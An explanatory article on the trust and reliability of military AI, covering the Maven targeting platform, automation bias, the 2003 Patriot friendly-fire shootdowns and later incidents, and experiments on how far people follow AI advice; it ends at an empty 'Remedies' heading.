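# Trust and reliability of AI in national defence, and why experts disagree about deploying it

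## What trust and reliability mean for military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise vehicles in drone video, steer weapons onto targets, rank strike options and draft plans. In the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used a software platform called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Officers, engineers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how far anyone should rely on such systems, partly because they mean different things by "reliable", "trust" and "AI".

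In Maven, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live satellite or drone video. When an officer selects the target, the platform ranks the forces that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and the officer can then order the strike from the same screen. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them (GZERO Media, 2026).

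Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said Army leaders wanted units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which leaves little time for checking. Accepting a possible target is a step short of ordering a strike, and the US military maintains that commanders always make the final call.

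Whether the targeter was wrong to keep clicking depends on how often the software errs, which he cannot find out from the screen. If it errs once in ten thousand detections, studying each one would waste his hour, but if it errs three times in ten, he is passing on mistakes that may kill people.

### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly for a stated time, or a stated number of uses, under stated conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar definition from an international standard. The conditions matter as much as the probability. If a drone hits 8 out of 10 targets over open fields in daylight, its reliability is 80 per cent under those conditions, but this result doesn't measure how well it will perform in fog.

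Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the success rate of Maven's models fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems.

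A false positive is something the system wrongly marks as a target or threat. Where real targets are rare, even a detector that looks accurate can produce more false positives than correct detections. In an invented example, 10,000 vehicles cross an area, 100 of them missile launchers, and a model flags 90 per cent of the launchers and only 2 per cent of everything else. It flags 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so about two flags in three are wrong. If the same model were used at a depot where half the vehicles are launchers, nearly every flag would be right. A single accuracy figure from a manufacturer is therefore not enough to predict how often the system's flags will be wrong in a particular setting.

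### Trust

Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system whose output they cannot fully check. A commander who sends trucks down a road because software has marked it clear of mines trusts the software much more than one who first sends engineers to probe the road. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) find that most definitions of trust include a sense of vulnerability, since trust requires risk. Some scholars would reserve the word for people because software has no motives. Balis and O'Neill apply it to machines too, but use it to mean only certain expectations about how the machine will perform.

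Trust is an attitude, and it can be mistaken. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which would justify that trust and depends on the properties of the system itself. For example, a cleaner display may make operators more willing to accept a system's detections without improving them.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its reliability on the task justifies. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps came close to this in 2024. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that General Cogbill graded Maven a "C", said that officials would welcome anything better, and described how the corps checked for errors. Too little trust is also dangerous, because a crew that ignores a working missile warning may not survive. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, points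 out that research on attitudes to technology finds tendencies towards both too much trust and too little.

Most of the worry, though, is about too much trust. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An analyst who has seen 200 correct detections may accept the next one even when a second camera shows a tractor. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* links the bias to the purpose of these systems, because software that relieves people of mental work also encourages them to hand over judgment they should have kept.

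Drawing on work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. In a hypothetical example, a machine errs in 10 cases out of 100 and a watchful operator catches nine of the errors, so one gets through. A better machine errs in only 2 cases out of 100, but the operator relaxes and catches only a quarter of the errors. On average, 1.5 errors now get through, more than with the less reliable machine. Experiments would have to test whether soldiers relax that much.

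### Degrees of human control

Military systems are commonly classified by what a person still has to do. A system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action, while a system with a human on the loop keeps operating unless the person supervising it steps in to stop it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

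Real weapons do not fit neatly into these categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives several examples. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably counts as autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a Russian attack drone, is also autonomous. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final target groups, but the drones could continue after losing the radio signal. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each engagement, which puts a human in the loop. The same drone could move from one category to the other if its operators received different orders.

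The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. US officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and judgment in this sense does not require manual control of the weapon.

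Maven does not fit neatly under the directive because it is mainly a decision-support system, software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The directive governs weapon systems, whereas the artillery targeter was looking at a screen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The proposal responds to a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

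### The systems that "AI" lumps together

Military AI systems differ as much in what they do as in how much control people have over them. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey the technology across armed forces, from missile guidance to office email, and argue that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. They would avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible. Of the many systems they list, four kinds account for most of the disputes.

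Image recognition labels objects in pictures, such as trucks, launchers and people. Its typical failures are false positives and distribution shift. At least in principle, someone can check whether an object labelled a truck was one, and engineers can retrain the model if it was not. Pfaff accepts reliability as a sound basis for trust in image recognition.

Guidance software steers a drone or missile in flight. Ukrainian firms, for example, sell "last mile" modules that keep a drone on its target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. Wood and colleagues think the main concerns with such limited weapons are reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. Their example is South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Those frames would make between 3.7 and 9.3 hours of film, and Wood and colleagues question whether that is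 enough for a weapon that kills. The comparison with film probably understates the variety of the training data, because engineers can choose varied still images, while consecutive film frames are nearly identical. Still, a large number of training images doesn't prove that a weapon is reliable.

People who use decision-support systems may rely too heavily on the output when they decide how to act, a problem that homing missiles mostly do not raise. How serious this is depends largely on the task. The American company Primer sells software that transcribes, translates and summarises Russian radio traffic, and it may misread a harmless local expression as a threat. A system that recommends people or buildings to strike can make an equally large error, but Wood and colleagues stress that a person may be leaving the decision about who lives or dies to the system.

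Large language models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. The most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, mostly of this type, are called frontier models. They can state falsehoods fluently, and their fluency is itself a risk. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) cites research in which users relied on a model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. How a model is used matters more than what type it is. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER tool uses a language model mainly to find relevant passages in defence policies, and readers can check those passages in the original documents. A campaign plan drafted by a model is harder to check because there is no source document to compare it with.

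An admiral who praises AI for sorting satellite images and a scholar who warns that AI might escalate a nuclear crisis may not disagree, because they are talking about different uses of AI. Maven adds to the confusion because one name covers image recognition, strike recommendations and language models, so there is no single answer to whether it is reliable. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that by September 2026 the name also covered logistics, readiness and budgeting.

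The advice to consider systems one at a time has a limit. In Maven, a language model can look for patterns across thousands of detections from image recognition. If the detections are wrong, the patterns may be wrong too, and testing either part alone could miss the error.

### The case for deployment and the case against

The first argument for deployment is usually speed. Whitworth reported that one targeting cell, in an exercise, had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes, and that 20 people using Maven had matched a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. There is also more data than people can look at. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

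A third argument is that people make mistakes that machines could avoid. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and less risky for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm.

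Ukrainian drone makers have a practical reason to use AI, since a drone that needs its pilot is useless once the enemy jams the radio. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) warns that militaries that underrate the technology may give a decisive advantage to rivals who adapt faster.

The same article gives nearly as much weight to the risk of overrating it, and calls some vendors' claims debatable. Unproven reliability is the most basic objection to deployment. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that statistical systems can give very different outputs after small changes in their inputs. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported his testimony and that of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who objected that people may trust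 these systems too much. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, since the person pressing it may lack the time or information to challenge the machine. Mysyshyn sees the danger in decisions shrinking from hours to minutes, which Whitworth counts as the benefit.

Other critics fear that AI could escalate a crisis into a larger conflict by leaving leaders less time to think. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief, links shorter decision times to this risk. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the alarming studies tested off-the-shelf language models, and simple instructions to be cautious made those models much less likely to escalate.

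The remaining objection concerns accountability. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the same hearing that fast targeting makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike. Chapa added that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. Some opponents go further and argue that a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is.

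### Three questions

These arguments are about different questions, and people often misunderstand each other because they switch between them. One question is whether the system is reliable, meaning how often this software does this task correctly in this terrain and against this enemy. That question has an answer even if nobody knows it.

A military AI system may be reliable even if nobody can demonstrate it. Militaries use trials and analysis, known as test and evaluation, to judge whether a system works and is fit for use. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* sets out Britain's requirement that its military AI be "demonstrably reliable". In its summary of Directive 3000.09, the Department of War likewise asks for reliability to be demonstrated under realistic conditions. But if no test range can imitate a particular war, a drone's makers might be right that it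 would work superbly there and still be unable to prove it.

Proof of reliability is perhaps nearly enough for a system that recognises tanks. Pfaff doubts that it is enough for plans and predictions, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious pattern. Since there is no correct answer to score the machine against, he would judge how well the people and software together adapt to what they meet. Klasing's objection does not depend on error rates either, because even if every yellow box on the targeter's screen were correct, it could still be unclear whether the targeter had decided anything.

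## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at those the software classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado bomber on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between those dates, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

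Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so few people would call it AI today. But its crews had to decide quickly whether to rely on a classification they could not fully check, much as Maven's users do now.

### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

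The first problem was the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query with a code that marks the aircraft as friendly. Ground crew tested the encrypted code, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The airmen had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they could use them only if they knew it had failed.

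The Tornado's pilot began his descent at just under 18,000 feet while a Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer also had criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery itself. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

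The symbol on the crew's screen now indicated a missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the track in Mode 4 and got no reply. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure in the Tornado might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The crew also had little outside help because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, relayed through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was cut off from the wider network, not that the machine was acting alone. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a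 fuller picture of the airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. They fired, killing both airmen instantly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. The crew broke no rule, because their rules of engagement let them fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

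Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin (2004)). That is fair, but the board was more certain about some causes than others. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement and that waiting would probably have prevented it.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened when commanders tried to add a safeguard to the automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, and the Army asked his laboratory to study the human side of the shootdowns.

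After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to hold their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until a crew made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready.

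He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker picked up an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

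An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He thought the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. His account also suggests that the control itself was at fault, since an officer could give an order intended as "get ready" that made the machine fire.

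In the F-16 incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

### False alarms among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, and Patriot batteries engaged nine real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

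Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000. Over 41,000 flights it raises about four false alarms. If it also detects all nine real missiles, there are about 13 alarms in total, and nearly a third of them are friendly aircraft, so it would be dangerous for an operator to trust every alarm. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles during the same 41,000 flights, the software would still raise about four false alarms, but they would make up less than half of one per cent of the total, and an operator who trusted every alarm would nearly always be right.

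The actual record was a little better than the invented one. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. They accounted for 18 per cent of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. These figures include only the mistakes that ended in a launch. The F/A-18 shootdown also fits the model imperfectly, because the false track came from interference rather than a misread aircraft.

The Defense Science Board counted possible observations instead of flights. There were about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, and several might observe the same aircraft. If every battery had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for error, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per observation would have produced about 250 false alarms. No battery observed every flight, so the true number of chances was lower. Still, a failure rate that would look negligible on a test range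 could plausibly lead to a death within a month.

### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board found that the system's largely automatic operation, and the training of operators to trust its software, fit such attacks but were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles. Once a person authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer mostly ran the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the risks of holding fire were enormous. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are more ambiguous. Hawley and his colleagues found early on that its algorithms were too "brittle" for this, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual situations. When the Army fielded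 Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed the automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came out of the war confident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then cut its crews' training and experience level. In a paper he drafted in 1992, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode. He says one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system.

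Hawley argues that even careful soldiers can fail at this job, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works and then taking over when it fails. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators who do less of the work also lose practice, which makes them slower to understand an emergency. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the crew has formal authority over it. Two shootdowns are too few to show how common such overtrust is, and measuring that requires controlled experiments.

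### Rival lessons

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order came close to applying the simplest lesson of the shootdowns, which is to take the decision away from the machine. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. In his view, the order put Patriot out of action, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles that needed stopping.

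The record from 2003 supports the case for automation in missile defence. The Defense Science Board rated eight of the nine engagements of real missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley also thinks that a large salvo would overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot. A crew that distrusted the system in such an attack might let missiles through.

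Better identification is a narrower remedy. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, that many training exercises had already shown this, and that it was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Ministry of Defence summary listed plans to check every aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off and to make the Tornado's cockpit warning work for all types of failure. These measures could well have saved the Tornado, but probably not the F/A-18 if, as Hawley believes, the battery fired at a track with no aircraft behind it.

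Training crews to doubt the machine might have helped in both cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to question the symbol on its screen, and in the other case a tactical director who understood the automatic mode better might not have given his order. But a crew that hesitates too long over a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it. By Hawley's account, the Army began to teach operators how to query a classification and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved on before they became experts. As of 2017, crews still made similar mistakes in tests when unscripted events occurred.

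The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control through changes to software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews need more ways to intervene but doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, however well the Army trains them. US policy already required "positive human control" of such systems, but he thinks that in practice this often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

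*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, treats brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles and its all-or-nothing automatic mode fit this view well. Yet the Army knew about the brittleness in the 1980s and at first told crews to avoid the automatic mode. Certification would have recorded a known weakness, but it would have prevented the accidents only if commanders had continued to respect the limits after 1991.

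### The USS Vincennes

An older accident complicates the case for giving people more control. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and received its civilian IFF code. Crew members nevertheless reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain, who had only minutes to decide, authorised the missile launch.

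The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. Some of the data were also misleading, because one operator had seen a military code that probably came from another aircraft at the airport the flight had left. The displays made the crew's task harder because they gave altitude as a number, and operators had to work out whether it was rising or falling.

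Requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, since the captain did approve the shot. Doubting the machine more might even have made things worse, because its altitude readings were right. The crew needed a reason to doubt their own first impression, and a display that made it obvious the airliner was climbing might have given them one.

### Friendly fire since 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also used the Aegis combat system, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and narrowly missed another. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. Hours earlier, the Gettysburg's carrier strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and missiles. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they mistook the approaching jets for anti-ship missiles.

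Navy investigators blamed the captain's decision to shoot, and nothing in the published findings suggests that the ship fired automatically. But faulty automation had helped to mislead him. The ship's IFF and Link 16, a network that shares aircraft positions, had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the system had tagged the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and that investigators cited a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working. As with the Tornado, a missing reply made a friendly aircraft look more suspicious.

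Officials emphasize different causes. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge its leaders forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group, but does not mention the equipment. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, senior officers told reporters that the IFF software problem extended well beyond the Gettysburg, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis. The same article notes that the ship had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Good evidence supports both explanations, and a crew with more practice in the group might have noticed sooner that its identification data were unreliable.

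Much less is known about the three US F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the losses to the dangers of automated weapons.

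That was premature. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. If the sources are right, a pilot probably fired, although faulty identification data could still have misled them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still cited only Central Command's March announcement for the cause.

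On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. Investigators have not yet established whether software, a person or a broken data link caused the misidentification.

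## Experiments on how far people trust military AI

Experiments let researchers choose when the machine errs and count how many people follow it anyway, which they cannot do with accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns. Most experiments with military tasks are recent, and their results conflict. Some participants gave up correct judgements because a machine disagreed with them, while others trusted it less than a human adviser or ignored it. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine performs better.

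### Following bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

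How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, meaning how much they knew and had heard about it and how much they had used it. In a statistical model of the results, people with the least background changed 20 per cent of their answers, those with a moderate background changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

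The rise is better supported than the fall, because three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.32 on a background scale from 0 to 1, so the estimate for experts rests on few people. About half of the advice was right, so changing an answer did not necessarily mean relying too much on AI. Someone who is guessing also loses nothing by taking advice, and the average participant did little better than guessing. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5.

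*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that simulated drone strikes with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random and that it would disagree with half of their answers, right or wrong.

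When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and the online participants 67.3 per cent. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent among the students and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, worse than chance, among the online participants. The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it, and participants still reversed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

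It would have been hard for participants to infer from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they could have. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time, a good machine is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 41 per cent of cases, or about five times in twelve. The random robot disagreed six times in twelve, and nobody told the participants who had been right. The online participants also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Following a more capable robot would have been sensible, so their mistake was to believe it was more capable without having seen it demonstrate this.

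None of these studies tested soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task did not resemble real target identification. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the young civilians. Those percentages are of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

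### Refusing or ignoring advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure probably exaggerates the aversion, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, and they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment had 236 cadets, each with five easy rounds, and four of its nine conditions gave AI advice, so it would have produced about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516, which suggests that it included nearly all of them.

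*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The paper's abstract reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" (reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage.

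Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, and reports that the experiments found no such bias. The complaint is fair, but a comparison between two sources of advice can't rule out overtrust. For example, an officer who approved 80 per cent of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 70 per cent of those proposed by an AI would be warier of the AI but might still be approving far too many of both. A gap in approval rates also doesn't show that the extra caution was a mistake.

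In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a phone or camera. The cadets aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels imitating the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. With 81 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The cadets also had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent, which even a correct label on a gun does not establish.

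### Why the results differ

Differences in what participants could check for themselves explain much of the conflict between these results. The Australian cadets could see the stranger and the gun. Holbrook's participants were trying to recall a symbol that had vanished, and those who gave in to the robot had been less sure to begin with. Students who gave in had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. Horowitz and Kahn similarly found that people who got every practice round right later changed 18 per cent of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed more than 25 per cent.

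Relying on a machine when in doubt is often sensible, but it means people rely on it most where they are least able to catch its errors. An officer who reviews a list of proposed strikes without seeing the intelligence behind each one is probably more like Holbrook's students than the Australian cadets.

The experiments mostly measure whether people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. None of the participants sat through hours of quiet before an emergency, as Patriot crews did. Pfaff worries that people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors from automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports Pfaff's worry, but the review appeared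 in a medical informatics journal, so it does not show how much less carefully soldiers would check.

### Stated trust and behaviour

Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed US cadets about AI in future wars. Lushenko later ran a conjoint experiment in the US military, asking people to judge hypothetical options whose features varied at random. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, respondents trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Such surveys show which systems people think they would accept, but can't show what the same people will do when an AI system's output contradicts their own judgement.

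At West Point, general trust in AI was a poor guide to behaviour. The cadets scored slightly higher than the young civilians on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Their answers to one item on the scale fit their behaviour better, as more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among the civilians, clearly more agreed than disagreed.

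In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked on command-and-control exercises for three months, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets moved towards that option, including 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human. When the assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again.

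Many of the cadets with a robot still said they distrusted it. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. The robot's argument that fewer people would die may have influenced the cadets more than the robot itself did. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because someone asked them again.

### Remedies

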